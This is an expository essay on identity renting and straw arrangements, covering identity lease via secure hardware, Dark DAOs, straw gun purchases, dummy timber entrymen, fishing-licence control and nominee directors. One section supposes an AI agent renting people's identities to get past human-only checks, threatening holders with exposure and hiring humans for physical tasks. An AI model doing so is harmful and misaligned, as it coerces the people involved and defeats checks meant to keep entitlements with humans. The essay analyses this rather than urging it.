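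The argument is much weaker against renting. A company that pays $30 after each $100 arrives doesn't need the identity to still be valid next year. If Daniel cancels, it loses one payment and has to pay to find a replacement. Re-registering is also harder if Daniel lives a day's travel from the nearest scanner, and a renter can deliberately recruit people who live that far away. Easy re-registration probably does more to turn sales into rentals than to end the trade, although holders then at least get paid every month, because the renter has to keep them content.

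### Hardware that the holder can't overrule

A renter would not need courts or threats if it could be certain that Daniel would keep his side of the bargain. For a long time, nobody knew how to provide that certainty between strangers. *TEEvil* (Puddu, Lain and colleagues, 2019) calls the business "identity lease" and examines what it would take to run it on a large scale. The two sides would need a fair exchange, in which the owner gets paid exactly when the renter gets the use of the account. The website would have to be kept from telling the renter's actions from the owner's, and both parties would want to be able to deny taking part.

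Fair exchange was the obstacle. The renter wants proof that the account did what they paid for, but most websites provide nothing that would serve as a receipt. Many electronic voting systems withhold receipts so that voters can't sell their votes. A trusted middleman could watch both sides, but would be the person police would question. A program on a public blockchain could hold the payment, but it would need evidence of the deal, which everyone else could then see.

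Puddu and colleagues replaced the middleman with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps a program's data secret even from the machine's owner and lets people elsewhere verify which code is running. The account owner gives the program the login details and says which actions to allow, such as "likes" but not posts. The renter deposits the payment, and the program releases it after carrying out the permitted actions and checking that they went through. The owner and renter don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the company that made the chip. The team built a version that let a renter act through somebody's Reddit account.

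This protects the owner's password from the renter, but the owner still knows the password and can change it. Key encumbrance solves this by having the sealed hardware create an account's private key and never reveal it to anyone, so Daniel has no hidden copy he could use to break the agreement. The holder can use the key only as the agreed rules allow. For example, the hardware might let Daniel sign in to websites while sending every payment from the fund to the company until March.

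Much of the research on this concerns votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that govern themselves through votes recorded on a blockchain. A "Dark DAO" is a secret cartel that buys those votes and pays if and only if the seller votes as directed. In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first practical Dark DAO, which used secure hardware, and a simpler version that kept fewer secrets. They did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders dominated most DAOs.

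Their reasoning bears directly on human-only entitlements, however. They proved, within a simple model of voters' interests, that the risk of systematic bribery rises as power spreads more widely. Five large voters can be influenced in person, but influencing ten thousand small ones requires automation. A payment of $100 to every verified human is about as widely spread as an entitlement can be, so a large-scale renter has the same reason to automate.

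*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from votes to whole accounts. It describes a wallet that lets several people rent, share or pool a single blockchain address, under rules that the hardware enforces and that leave no direct trace on the blockchain. This undermines any system that assumes each address has one owner, such as airdrops and "soulbound" tokens. Designers made soulbound tokens non-transferable so that holding one would be evidence about the holder, but the wallet lets people transfer control of the address that contains the token.

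Mahimna Kelkar, Ari Juels, Buterin and others have proposed a countermeasure called a proof of complete knowledge. An ordinary cryptographic proof shows that a user can get a signature from a key, which Daniel can do even if a sealed chip controls it. A proof of complete knowledge shows that the user has had unrestricted access to the key itself. Secure hardware can provide this proof by certifying that it has given the user a plain copy of the key. If the fund required such a proof, the company could no longer be sure that Daniel had no copy, and he would again be able to take the money.

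The proof has three limits. It shows only that someone has had the full key, and that person is the company if the company is holding the phone at the time. It may also rule out some wallets that restrict a key's use to protect honest people from theft. And it restores only the opportunity to defect, which a holder won't use if they depend on the renter or have never heard of the fund.

Hardware also can't supply Daniel's face for a liveness check, so even if his key is encumbered, he can still stop cooperating at the next one. If the fund lets him re-register by iris alone, he can cancel the encumbered key whenever he likes. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from supposedly sealed chips, so anyone who keeps valuable accounts in one has to worry about the next attack. Complete knowledge and re-registration therefore work best together, because complete knowledge stops a renter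 from locking up the key and re-registration makes the key matter less.

So far, simpler methods seem to have been good enough. Ohlhaver and colleagues observed that people who wanted votes in Idena preferred to buy participants' time and accounts outside the system. The researchers suspected that this was easier than encumbering keys. The Dark DAO and Liquefaction papers prove that a renter can use a machine to bind a stranger, but they don't show that many renters have needed to.

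### Whether an AI agent is a weaker renter

An AI agent seems at first to have little means of holding Daniel to the bargain. It can't own the flat, sue for it or stand outside his door. A human operator might go to court, but would have to explain the arrangement in public. If nobody directs the agent, there is no one to claim the money back, as Patel did. The agent can't rely on family loyalty either, and Daniel may have fewer scruples about cheating a machine than about cheating a cousin.

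Many of these handicaps matter less than they seem to. Where courts refuse to enforce such deals, a human renter can't sue either. An agent can threaten exposure by message, and because it can't go to prison, it may have less to fear than a human renter from carrying out the threat, though its operator could still face charges. If a job requires someone to be physically present, the agent could try to hire a person.

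In other respects the agent is better placed than a human renter to enforce the bargain. It can watch an account all night and move each payment within seconds of its arrival, before Daniel has seen it. It can pay him daily, so that neither side ever owes the other much. It can also run the same escrow program with a thousand holders at almost no extra cost per person, whereas a human organiser would have to remember who was owed what. If all this cut the company's expected loss from $30 a month to $5, the most it could pay Daniel would rise from $60 to $85. Reliable enforcement can also benefit Daniel. He might get some of that increase, depending on competition, and escrow protects him from a renter who takes the $100 and disappears.

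Automation also makes the agent vulnerable, because a thousand holders who deal with one program can tell one another how to trick it. The agent could lose all its accounts on the same day through a flaw that would lose a human organiser only one.

The kind of asset probably matters more than the kind of renter. Tokens are the agent's best case, because a program can control them completely and a holder who never had the key can't take them. According to Taxscan, India's government says its benami law also covers crypto assets, but officials would first have to discover that somebody else controlled the address. Land is the worst case, because no escrow program can stop Daniel from taking his passport to the land registry and selling the plot. In a country with the Philippine rule, the agent would have no claim to the proceeds.

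## Straw buyers of guns, homestead land and fishing licences

A woman who buys a gun for her boyfriend can betray him only in the few minutes between the shop counter and the car park, whereas a man who holds a flat for a hidden owner can betray that owner at any time for years. Once the boyfriend has the gun, he needs nothing more from her, so he can do without the threats, signed papers and sealed chips that other renters rely on. The state has only those few minutes to stop him. It has longer to catch a company that claims public land through hired settlers, and longer still to catch one that fishes on someone else's licence, because the company needs the licence holder every season.

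### How a straw buyer passes a gun check

US federal law bars convicted felons and several other groups from having guns, and relies on licensed dealers to turn them away. Kagan (2014) set out the steps in *Abramski v. United States*, the Supreme Court's main decision on straw purchases. The customer normally has to come to the shop in person. The dealer examines photo identification and records the customer's name, age and address. The customer then fills in Form 4473, which includes the question "Are you the actual transferee/buyer" and a warning that anyone acquiring the gun on behalf of another person is not. Finally, the dealer checks the customer's details against a national database of people who may not own guns. The dealer keeps the form so that police who find the gun at a crime scene can trace it to the buyer.

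A straw buyer with a clean record can pass these checks by lying only about who the actual buyer is. The identification is genuine, and the database correctly shows that this customer may own a gun. No database can be used to detect the lie, because it concerns a private agreement.

The dealer can't infer that agreement from the purchase either. The form allows a customer to buy a gun as a gift, and most private owners may later resell a gun as long as they have no reason to believe that the new owner is barred from having one. Suppose Jones buys a pistol and hands it to Smith that evening. The dealer sees the same customer and driving licence whether Jones paid for the pistol himself as a present, which is legal, or used money Smith gave him that morning, which makes it a crime to tick the box.

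Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, was an unusually sympathetic straw buyer. He offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle because he thought his old police card would get him a discount. His uncle sent him a $400 cheque with "Glock 19 handgun" written on it. Abramski told the dealer that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and gave his uncle the gun. Federal agents found his uncle's receipt while searching Abramski's home over a different crime. His uncle could legally own a gun, so Abramski argued that the lie made no difference. He also made the broader argument that the law applied only to the person at the counter, so lying about the actual buyer would never matter, even if that buyer was a felon.

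The Court rejected both arguments. Kagan read "person" in the statute to mean whoever was meant to end up with the gun. Otherwise the dealer would check a go-between instead of the real buyer, and police who traced the gun would find someone who might know almost nothing about its owner. In one earlier case, a straw buyer had bought assault rifles for a man she knew only as "El Mano". The uncle's eligibility didn't help Abramski, because the dealer is supposed to establish that, and a nephew has no access to the database. Eligible people may also have reasons to hide, as did one who used straw buyers to build an arsenal for an attack on the government.

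According to SCOTUSblog's case summary, *Abramski v. United States*, four of the nine justices disagreed. They thought Congress had chosen to regulate sales at the counter and leave later transfers largely alone, which was close to Abramski's broader argument. The statute never mentions straw buyers, so their reading was reasonable, but it would have made the background check nearly useless against anyone whose friend would buy the gun for them. Until 1995, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) took a middle position, treating the lie as important only if the real buyer could not legally have a gun.

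### A heavier penalty, but no register

Before 2022, prosecutors had to charge straw buyers with making false statements, punishable by up to ten years in prison for deceiving the dealer about something that affected the sale's legality and up to five for a false entry in the dealer's records. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2022) notes that people sometimes dismissed such cases as mere paperwork violations. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 made straw purchasing an offence in its own right, punishable by up to 15 years, or 25 if the straw buyer knows or has good reason to believe that somebody will use the gun in a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking. Courts can also take the proceeds and impose a fine of twice the profits.

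The new offence is narrower than the old ones in that, under the U.S. Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms* (2023), the straw must know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the other person is barred from having a gun, plans a serious crime with it, or will pass it to someone who fits either description. Abramski's favour to his uncle would probably fall outside it, though he would still be guilty of lying on the form. A stranger who takes $100 to buy a pistol and asks no questions is a harder case, because a jury would have to decide whether the circumstances gave him reasonable cause to believe any of this.

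Congress also recognised that some straw buyers have little choice. It asked the commission that writes sentencing guidelines to make sentences severe enough to deter straw buyers without significant criminal records, but also to take account of coercion and domestic violence.

However, the Act did not help the authorities track guns after the sale. It bars anyone from reading the new section as permission to set up a federal register of guns, their owners or their transfers. As the Congressional Research Service points out, a straw purchase becomes visibly illegal only when the straw buyer hands the gun over. Without a register, officials generally need a witness, a recording or the gun itself to find out whether the buyer still has it.

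### How much trafficking goes through straw buyers

ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*, published in January 2025, has the newest figures. Straw buyers or straw-buying rings were involved in 3,305 of 8,373 trafficking investigations, or 39.5%, slightly below the 40.7% that involved unlicensed dealing. The investigations began between 2017 and 2021, so the figures predate almost all the effects of the 2022 law. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*, an earlier volume of the same assessment, shows the share rising from 38.1% in 2017 to 42.6% in 2021.

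These percentages leave out 1,335 investigations in which agents could not identify how the guns had reached the illegal market. If none of those involved a straw buyer, the true share would be 34%. The figures also cover only cases that agents chose to pursue, which may not resemble illegal gun buying in general. SCOTUSblog's *No stand-in gun buyers allowed* (2014) reported that the majority in *Abramski* cited data indicating that straw buyers were involved in about half of trafficking investigations. A change in what agents investigate could account for the difference.

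Most straw-buying operations seem to be small. The cases involved an average of 11 guns, compared with 57 when a licensed dealer was trafficking. But agents linked guns to a shooting in about 24% of the straw cases for which they had information, compared with 15% of trafficking cases overall. Of the 1,841 women the agents identified as traffickers, 72% were straw buyers. This is consistent with men who can't pass the background check sending partners who can, although the assessment doesn't give the number of women who were buying for partners.

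Nobody knows a straw buyer's chance of getting caught. Of the suspects whom ATF referred to prosecutors in all kinds of trafficking case, about two-thirds were convicted. Among those who went to prison, the most common sentence was two years or less. The new law's 15-year maximum may therefore overstate the risk a typical straw buyer faces, and it can't deter people who haven't heard of it.

### Dealers who look away, and dealers who fear a sting

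A dealer can sometimes spot a straw purchase that the database check misses, because the real buyer may come along, choose the gun and pay cash. But dealers lose sales if they ask too many questions.

*Buying a handgun for someone else* (Sorenson and Vittes, 2003) tested how gun dealers respond to would-be straw buyers. Callers telephoned 120 dealers, six in each of 20 large US cities, and told each one of three stories, assigned at random. When the caller wanted a handgun for himself or herself, 87.5% of dealers were willing to sell. About seven in ten were willing when the gun was a gift for a girlfriend or boyfriend, which is legal. When the caller said that the girlfriend or boyfriend "needs" it, which was meant to suggest a straw purchase, 52.5% were still willing. In a smaller test, callers told 20 dealers that the partner wasn't allowed to buy a gun, and four still agreed to sell.

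Random assignment makes it likely that the story caused the fall from 87.5% to 52.5%, so many dealers did notice. But the request was ambiguous enough that some may have taken it for a gift, and a dealer who says yes on the phone might still refuse at the counter. When callers in California made a similar request in 2005, 30 of 149 retailers agreed, and those 30 had been no more likely than the others to sell guns that police later traced. A telephone test may therefore be better at measuring how carelessly dealers talk than at identifying the shops that supply criminals.

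In the late 1990s, police in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, ran undercover stings on gun dealers they suspected of allowing illegal sales, and the cities then sued some of those dealers. Webster and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, counted the guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of their retail sale. A gun that moves that fast from shop to crime is more likely to have come through a straw buyer or another trafficker. They compared the counts before and after the stings, and with counts in other cities that had no stings.

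In Chicago the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). It fell gradually in Detroit and didn't change significantly in Gary. The comparison cities showed no shift at the time of the stings in Chicago and Detroit, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation. The study can't separate the effect of the stings from that of the lawsuits, and some criminals may have switched to older guns, which the measure excludes. Even so, a fall of nearly half is large for an investigation of a few shops. Police can't watch every potential straw buyer, but stings can make dealers worry that any such buyer is an undercover officer.

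Dealers also hold records that can expose a straw buyer after the sale. In *How One ATF Proposal Could Supercharge Straw Purchasing*, an article for the gun-control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) describes a married couple in Toledo, Ohio. Melissa Hutchinson redeemed a pistol at a pawnshop in December 2021 and bought a shotgun there about a month later. Both times, a camera filmed her handing the gun to her husband, who had a robbery conviction. An employee reported them a week after the second sale, and both pleaded guilty. Parsons argues that a proposed ATF rule would make such purchases between spouses easier.

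In Oregon the records went unexamined for longer. O'Donnell (2026), in *Trafficking Spotlight*, also for Everytown, reports that five people, often giving the same address, bought at least 146 guns from one shop in just over a year. One of them spent more than $56,000 on 91 guns. The buyers often paid cash for several guns at a time and timed their visits to the shop's deliveries. An ATF agent noticed the pattern in July 2025 during a routine inspection. The man who bought the 91 guns appears to have been ineligible to buy them, so this was not purely a case of eligible buyers fronting for others. The pattern would have been just as visible if it had been, but a straw buyer who buys only one gun leaves no such pattern in the records.

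### Dummy entrymen and the forests of Oregon

The Homestead Act of 1862 offered 160 acres of US public land to a settler for little more than the filing fees. The applicant had to swear that the claim was for their own "exclusive use and benefit". They received title only after living on the land and farming it for five years, and two witnesses had to confirm this. A settler who did not want to wait five years could buy the land after six months' residence, usually for $1.25 an acre. Congress raised this residence requirement to fourteen months in 1891.

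The Timber and Stone Act of 1878 dropped the residence condition because it covered forest and rocky ground that was unfit for farming. One person could buy 160 acres for $400, or $2.50 an acre, after swearing that they had made no agreement to pass the land to anyone else. The Act first applied to the Pacific states and Nevada, and later to all states with federal public land.

A quarter of a square mile of forest is of limited use to someone without a sawmill, and a sawmill needs many such plots. The land that the law reserved for individuals was therefore worth much more to companies, just as the invented work licence was worth $1,000 a month to an agent and $200 to a human. Companies paid people to file claims for them. Americans called a claim an entry and called these hired claimants dummy entrymen.

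Stephen Puter, an Oregon land dealer who wrote *Looters of the Public Domain* (1908) in jail, described how one company acquired redwood forest near Eureka, California. Its agents recruited sailors from boarding houses and took them to the courthouse, where the foreigners among them became eligible to claim land by declaring that they intended to become citizens. The sailors then went to the land office and claimed plots that the company had already chosen. At a notary's, they signed deeds that left the buyer's name blank. Each received $50 and went back to his ship. The blank deed worked like a nominee director's undated resignation letter, since the company could complete it without finding the sailor again.

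The price in a famous later deal gives a rough idea of the profit. In 1900 the timber magnate Frederick Weyerhaeuser and his partners bought 900,000 acres of forest in Washington State for $6 an acre. At that price, 160 acres were worth $960. After paying the government $400 and the sailor $50, a company would have had $510 left for its other costs and profit. The sailor would have received about a tenth of the gain. His small share is unsurprising, because he could not have used the forest himself, many others in the port could have replaced him, and he was about to sail away.

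The Supreme Court made such arrangements easier to disguise. In *United States v. Budd* (1892), it held that the Timber and Stone Act forbade only agreements to transfer the land made before the claim. Someone could lawfully buy a plot in the hope of selling it at a profit the following week. A company could therefore spread word that it paid good prices for claims in a certain valley, without promising anything to anyone. In *Williamson v. United States* (1908), the Court struck down a land office rule that made claimants swear again, when they completed the purchase, that they were acting for themselves, because Congress had required that oath only with the first application.

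An entryman who swore a false oath, as the sailor did, could go to prison for perjury and lose both the land and the money paid for it. But a later purchaser who knew nothing of the fraud could keep the land, and from 1891 the government had only six years after issuing a title to sue for its cancellation. A company that bought through an intermediary and waited therefore had a good chance of secure ownership.

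The Oregon land fraud trials, which began in 1904, showed that checks on residence could fail too. Puter's ring had obtained homesteads high in the Cascade mountains, where hardly anyone could have farmed. The ring wanted them because the government planned to make the area a forest reserve, and owners inside a reserve could exchange their plots for public land elsewhere. On paper, the claimants had built houses and grown crops. Witnesses swore that this was true, and an official inspection wrongly confirmed it.

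The special prosecutor, Francis Heney, traced the fraud to officials who were supposed to stop it. In 1905 a jury convicted Senator John Mitchell of taking money to push a client's claims through the land office, and he died while his appeal was pending. Another jury convicted Congressman John Williamson of arranging for people to make false timber claims, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in Williamson v. United States (1908). Binger Hermann, who had run the land office in Washington between two periods in Congress, went on trial in 1910, but the jury could not agree on a verdict.

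Historians have no reliable total for what the public lost. The government sold nearly 14 million acres under the Timber and Stone Act, and historians generally think that much of this land soon passed to companies and speculators. If all of it had been worth the $6 an acre that Weyerhaeuser paid, selling it for $2.50 an acre would have cost the Treasury about $49 million. This figure is only an illustration, because prices varied enormously and some buyers were honest. It also leaves out the timber land that companies obtained through homestead claims.

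Recent estimates of fraud on ordinary homesteads are much lower than older ones. Many twentieth-century historians, including Fred Shannon, portrayed the Homestead Act as riddled with fraud. Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo examined individual claims in two Nebraska counties for *Homesteading the Plains* (2017) and concluded that fewer than one in ten were fraudulent. Their sample was farmland, where a family that wanted to farm could use the whole plot, so it is weak evidence about fraud in the Oregon forests.

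The government eventually found two remedies that didn't require it to prove what each entryman had privately agreed. From the end of 1908, it priced timber claims by appraisal instead of selling them at the flat minimum. If a claim worth $960 costs $960, no profit is left to pay a dummy. The second remedy was for a railway that had received land on condition that it sell only to actual settlers, in plots of up to 160 acres and for no more than $2.50 an acre. The railway sold large blocks to timber companies instead. In 1916 Congress took back about 2.8 million acres that the railway still owned, and paid it compensation. Officials had only one large owner to deal with in this case, and its own sales records showed what it had done.

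### Canadian fishers who work for a hidden licence owner

A forest company needed its dummy for only an afternoon, but a fish-processing company in Atlantic Canada that wants the benefit of a small-boat licence needs someone to fish under it year after year.

In 1979, Canada adopted a policy to keep processing companies from acquiring licences for inshore boats, which are under about 20 metres long. A related rule, known as owner-operator, requires the licence holder to be aboard and do the fishing. The aim is to keep the income in coastal towns and stop a few companies from controlling the whole trade. A licence holder who falls ill can appoint a substitute, normally for no more than five years in total.

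The companies gained control of licences through credit. A lobster licence in a good area can cost more than a million Canadian dollars, which few young fishers can borrow from a bank. A processor offers to pay for the licence and perhaps the boat. In return, the fisher signs what the government calls a controlling agreement. The licence stays in the fisher's name, but the company decides who buys the catch and at what price, or when the fisher must transfer the licence and to whom. An inspector who boards the boat will find the licence holder hauling the traps, so the fisher passes the test for use but may still receive little more than a wage.

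In 2007 the fisheries department asked inshore licence holders to declare whether they had such an agreement. Those who did could keep their licences but had seven years to end it. Kirby Elson, a Labrador fisher who had an agreement with two processing companies, asked the minister for an exemption, and the minister refused. The government could withhold his licence because it knew about the agreement. Elson lost in the Federal Court in 2017 and in the Federal Court of Appeal in 2019, which confirmed that such an agreement was a valid reason to withhold a licence.

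The 2007 rule was only a policy about who could get a licence, so a company that arranged a secret agreement broke no law merely by controlling the licence. Parliament amended the Fisheries Act in 2019 to allow stronger rules, and new regulations took effect in April 2021. They forbid a licence holder to hand over the use or control of the licence's rights, and they forbid anyone else to use or control them, so the company is now liable too. Breaking fisheries regulations can bring a fine of up to C$500,000 for a first offence, and the company presumably has more money to lose than the fisher. Asking a court to enforce the agreement is also riskier for the company now, since it would have to produce the evidence against itself.

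There is little evidence on compliance. Representatives of independent fishers told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that companies were still controlling licences through hidden agreements, but they have an interest in stricter enforcement and could not give a count. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published estimate of how many inshore licences companies still control. Declarations are a poor basis for one, because people with hidden agreements are the most likely to lie.

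It is also hard to distinguish an ordinary loan from one that gives the lender control. Suppose a fisher owes a processor C$1 million and sells it every lobster. She might be an ordinary borrower with a reliable customer. But if the processor sets the price so low that she can never repay the debt, it controls her licence even if no clause in the contract gives it that power. An investigator would have to compare her prices with her neighbours' and work out whether she could realistically leave the arrangement.

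### Whether later checks did better

| Entitlement | What officials or dealers checked | When | Who was liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Identity, criminal record and a declaration | At the counter | The straw, the real buyer and any dealer who knew |
| Timber claim | Eligibility and an oath | Mainly on application | The claimant for perjury and the organisers for conspiracy; an innocent later buyer kept the land |
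| Homestead | The same, plus residence and farming | On application and again before granting title | As for timber |
| Inshore fishing licence | Who was fishing, and a declaration about control | During the season and when deciding on licences | The licence holder and, since 2021, the company |

Homesteads and timber claims offer the closest thing to a comparison. The same land office ran both, and both required a similar oath, but only homesteaders had to come back and show years of use. The low fraud rate in Nebraska suggests that this helped. A hired claimant would want far more than $50 to spend five years on the prairie. But farmland was also worth about as much to a settler as to a company, while timber land was worth much more to the company, so companies had less reason to cheat to get homesteads. Where a homestead had valuable trees on it, as in the Cascades, the ring bought witnesses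 and an inspection as well as claimants.

Checking who uses a fishing licence is of limited help when the company renting it wants the holder to do the fishing. Requiring the holder to go to sea adds nothing to the company's costs if it would have had to hire a crew anyway. Only a check on who benefits, meaning who sets the price and who keeps the profit, can distinguish a holder who works for the company from an independent owner. This check is slower and more intrusive than looking at who is on the boat, and nobody has yet shown how often it works.

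The United States has largely ruled out checking on gun buyers after the sale, so the measure with the best evidence, the police sting, targets the seller. Canada likewise extended liability to the fish-processing company, and Congress took land back from the railway. A sailor who has signed a blank deed may be at sea before anyone reads it, but a dealer, a processor or a railway takes part in many transactions and has a business to lose.

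## Nominee directors and hidden company owners

Someone who wants to hide behind a company can usually buy everything they need from a corporate service provider, a business that registers companies for customers. For an extra fee, many providers supply nominees, people who appear as the company's director and shareholder. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, so at least one directorship in each company is reserved for humans. Unlike Daniel, who can register with his fund only once, a nominee can be the director of thousands of companies.

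### From the order form to the bank account

Suppose a customer wants to own a warehouse without appearing on any public record. The customer chooses a country and fills in a company formation provider's order form, which may have tick boxes for a nominee director and a nominee shareholder. The provider then registers a company in the nominees' names. In law, the nominee director now runs the company and the nominee shareholder owns it.

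Private documents give both powers back to the customer. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a report for the World Bank and the United Nations, describes a nominee director signing the usual power of attorney and undated resignation letter, plus a waiver of claims against the real owner. A trust deed can state that the nominee holds the shares for the customer. The customer can then buy the warehouse in the company's name, and the nominee does little except sign the yearly minutes. One provider told the researchers that the service "is basically renting another person's name".

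The owner still takes a risk, because a nominee director has a director's legal powers. Owners who hide better also tend to have less control. The proxies who held Ferdinand Marcos's embezzled wealth in Switzerland apparently took control of many of the assets after his death, against his family's wishes. A lawyer who had worked as a nominee told one of the researchers that he could ignore instructions from an owner who had suffered a mental breakdown, and he could presumably have ignored a healthy owner too.

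Most nominee arrangements are probably lawful and harmless. Stockbrokers hold shares in their own names so that trades settle quickly. An investor in a company may appoint a director to look after its interests on the board. Politicians sometimes place their holdings with other people to avoid conflicts of interest. Australia requires companies to have a locally resident director, so a foreign owner who knows nobody there has to find one.

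Nominee directors generally have the same legal duties as other directors and can't sign them away. A nominee who knows nothing about the company is therefore neglecting those duties, even where selling nominee services is legal. A Canadian woman who received $100 for each of 200 directorships testified that she did "literally nothing more" than sign papers. She had not worried about whether the papers were legal, because lawyers had sent them.

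### One name on thousands of companies

Providing nominee directors was once an industry on the small Channel Island of Sark. According to The Irish Times' *Report urges Channel Islands to tighten rules*, an account of Andrew Edwards's 1998 review for the British government, Sark's 575 residents held around 15,000 directorships, an average of about 26 each. Three residents held between 1,600 and 3,000 each. Part of the attraction was tax, because English law considers where a company is managed, and a director on Sark helped an owner claim that the company was not run from Britain. One estimate in The Irish Times was that residents in the business earned an average of £20,000 to £40,000 a year.

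In 1999 the British government had a court disqualify one of the islanders, Philip Croshaw, and announced a "fatal blow" against nominee directorships. The Independent pointed out that he would lose only five of his several thousand. Others moved to Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius, Vanuatu and Nevis and carried on, as ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All* found. (ICIJ is the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.)

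The scale became clearer in 2012, when ICIJ, the Guardian and the BBC linked 28 nominees to more than 21,500 companies, an average of nearly 770 each. South China Morning Post's *Revealed* reported that Sarah and Edward Petre-Mears, a couple who had moved from Sark to Nevis, had sold their services to more than 2,000 entities, whose activities ranged from Russian luxury property to casino sites. The total depends on which nominees are counted. Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012) gives the same main figures but also mentions a group of some 20 nominees with more than 19,000 companies. The blog Naked Capitalism (2012) traced just under 11,000 of the companies to 16 nominees who had worked closely with a single New Zealand provider, GT Group.

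GT Group's best-known nominee was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old recent immigrant who cooked at a Burger King in Auckland. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) describes how, in December 2009, Thai forces seized a cargo plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. Investigators traced the plane to a company whose only director was Lu. GT Group had paid her $15 for each signature, and she apparently knew nothing about the weapons. A court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address but imposed no penalty. The people who arranged the shipment remained unknown.

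Ireland, where many of the Sark directors' companies were registered, responded in 1999 by limiting most people to 25 directorships. With that limit, the 21,500 companies would have needed at least 860 nominees instead of 28. Like an iris scan, the rule mainly hinders large operations. The registrar can enforce it only when it can tell that two similar names belong to one person, and an owner can avoid it by registering the company in another country.

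### Twenty-one invented customers

An earlier report, also called *Global Shell Games*, describes a study in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman measured how easily an ordinary customer can buy an untraceable company. Scandals such as Lu's can't show this, because they are only the cases that came to light. The researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to buy a company. Each consultant mentioned tax, legal liability and confidentiality, and asked about the price and the identity documents required.

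The researchers were testing a rule from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that sets international standards against money laundering. The rule requires countries to make sure authorities can find out who really owns a company. The researchers argued that in practice this depends on providers collecting proof of identity from customers. They counted a reply as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, partly compliant if it asked for something weaker, and non-compliant if it offered a company without asking for any identification.

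The low-risk consultants came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. The researchers suggested corruption by using consultants from countries such as Uzbekistan and Equatorial Guinea who said they worked in government procurement. They suggested terrorist financing by using citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the international rule, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions to providers at random.

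Across all the replies, 48% failed to ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The international part of the experiment, which included only a few US firms, gave these results:

| Customer | Emails | No reply | No identification required | Certified photo identification required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
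| Terrorist-financing risk | 425 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Offers extra payment | 381 | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Mentions the rule | 391 | 48.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Mentions penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% |

(The remaining providers refused or asked for weaker identification.)

Findley and his co-authors found it especially worrying that providers asked the apparently corrupt customers for certified documents less often than low-risk customers. But most of the difference came from providers who didn't reply at all. Among those who did reply, 34% asked the low-risk customers for certified identification and 33% asked the apparently corrupt ones. Comparing only replies is less reliable than comparing all the emails, since the firms that didn't reply may have been the more careful ones. Still, the warning signs seem to have scared off some providers, while the rest treated an Uzbek procurement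 consultant much like a Norwegian customer.

Providers were warier of customers who appeared to be financing terrorism, though one offered such a customer an anonymous company for an extra $25. Offering more money made providers less likely to demand certified documents, but no more likely to sell a company without any identification. This result is therefore weaker evidence of bribery than the researchers suggested.

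When firms did not reply, the reason was usually unrelated to risk. The researchers wrote again to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business, and about nine in ten did not answer that message either.

The results varied more by country than by customer. A customer would have had to approach an average of 25 providers in tax havens to get an offer without an identity check, but only 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Providers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. In the separate US sample, about four in ten of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and only ten of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents. Mentioning the US tax authority reduced offers without identification from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%, but mentioning FATF, an international body that can't inspect providers, made no significant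 difference. Providers seem to care more about a national authority that might inspect them.

The researchers bought no companies, so some providers might have asked for documents before completing a sale. But a passport shows only who is asking for the company, so a customer could satisfy even the strictest provider while acting for somebody else. The negotiations took place by email, so an AI agent could presumably conduct them as well as a human.

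### A decade of stricter rules

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with slightly over 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, while requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The results give no sign of improvement, but the apparent decline may not be real, because the second list of providers came from a more thorough search and the industry had changed.

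The rules, by contrast, had become much stricter. The same paper scored financial-secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015, and by 2015 even the worst performers had better laws on paper than most of the best had in 1990. Providers did comply somewhat better where laws were tougher, with differences in the 2010 legal scores accounting for about a sixth of the variation in compliance between jurisdictions in the first experiment. In a blog post also called *Global Shell Games*, Sharman reported almost no correspondence between FATF's own ratings and what providers did.

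Banks were not much better at judging risk. For a companion study, the researchers set up 12 real companies and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts. The customers' risk profiles made almost no difference to the banks' willingness to open an account, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*. About a third of the replies that asked for more documents didn't specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so a nominee's passport might have been enough.

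### What nominees cost, and who offers them

None of the emails in the later round asked for a nominee, but Nielson and Sharman report that 14% of the providers willing to do business suggested one anyway. That figure includes 75 mentions in emails that turned the customer down, and without them it is about 12%. Customers who insisted on secrecy were offered nominees no more often than low-risk customers were (1.8% of emails against 2.0%), so nominees appear to be a standard product offered to almost anyone.

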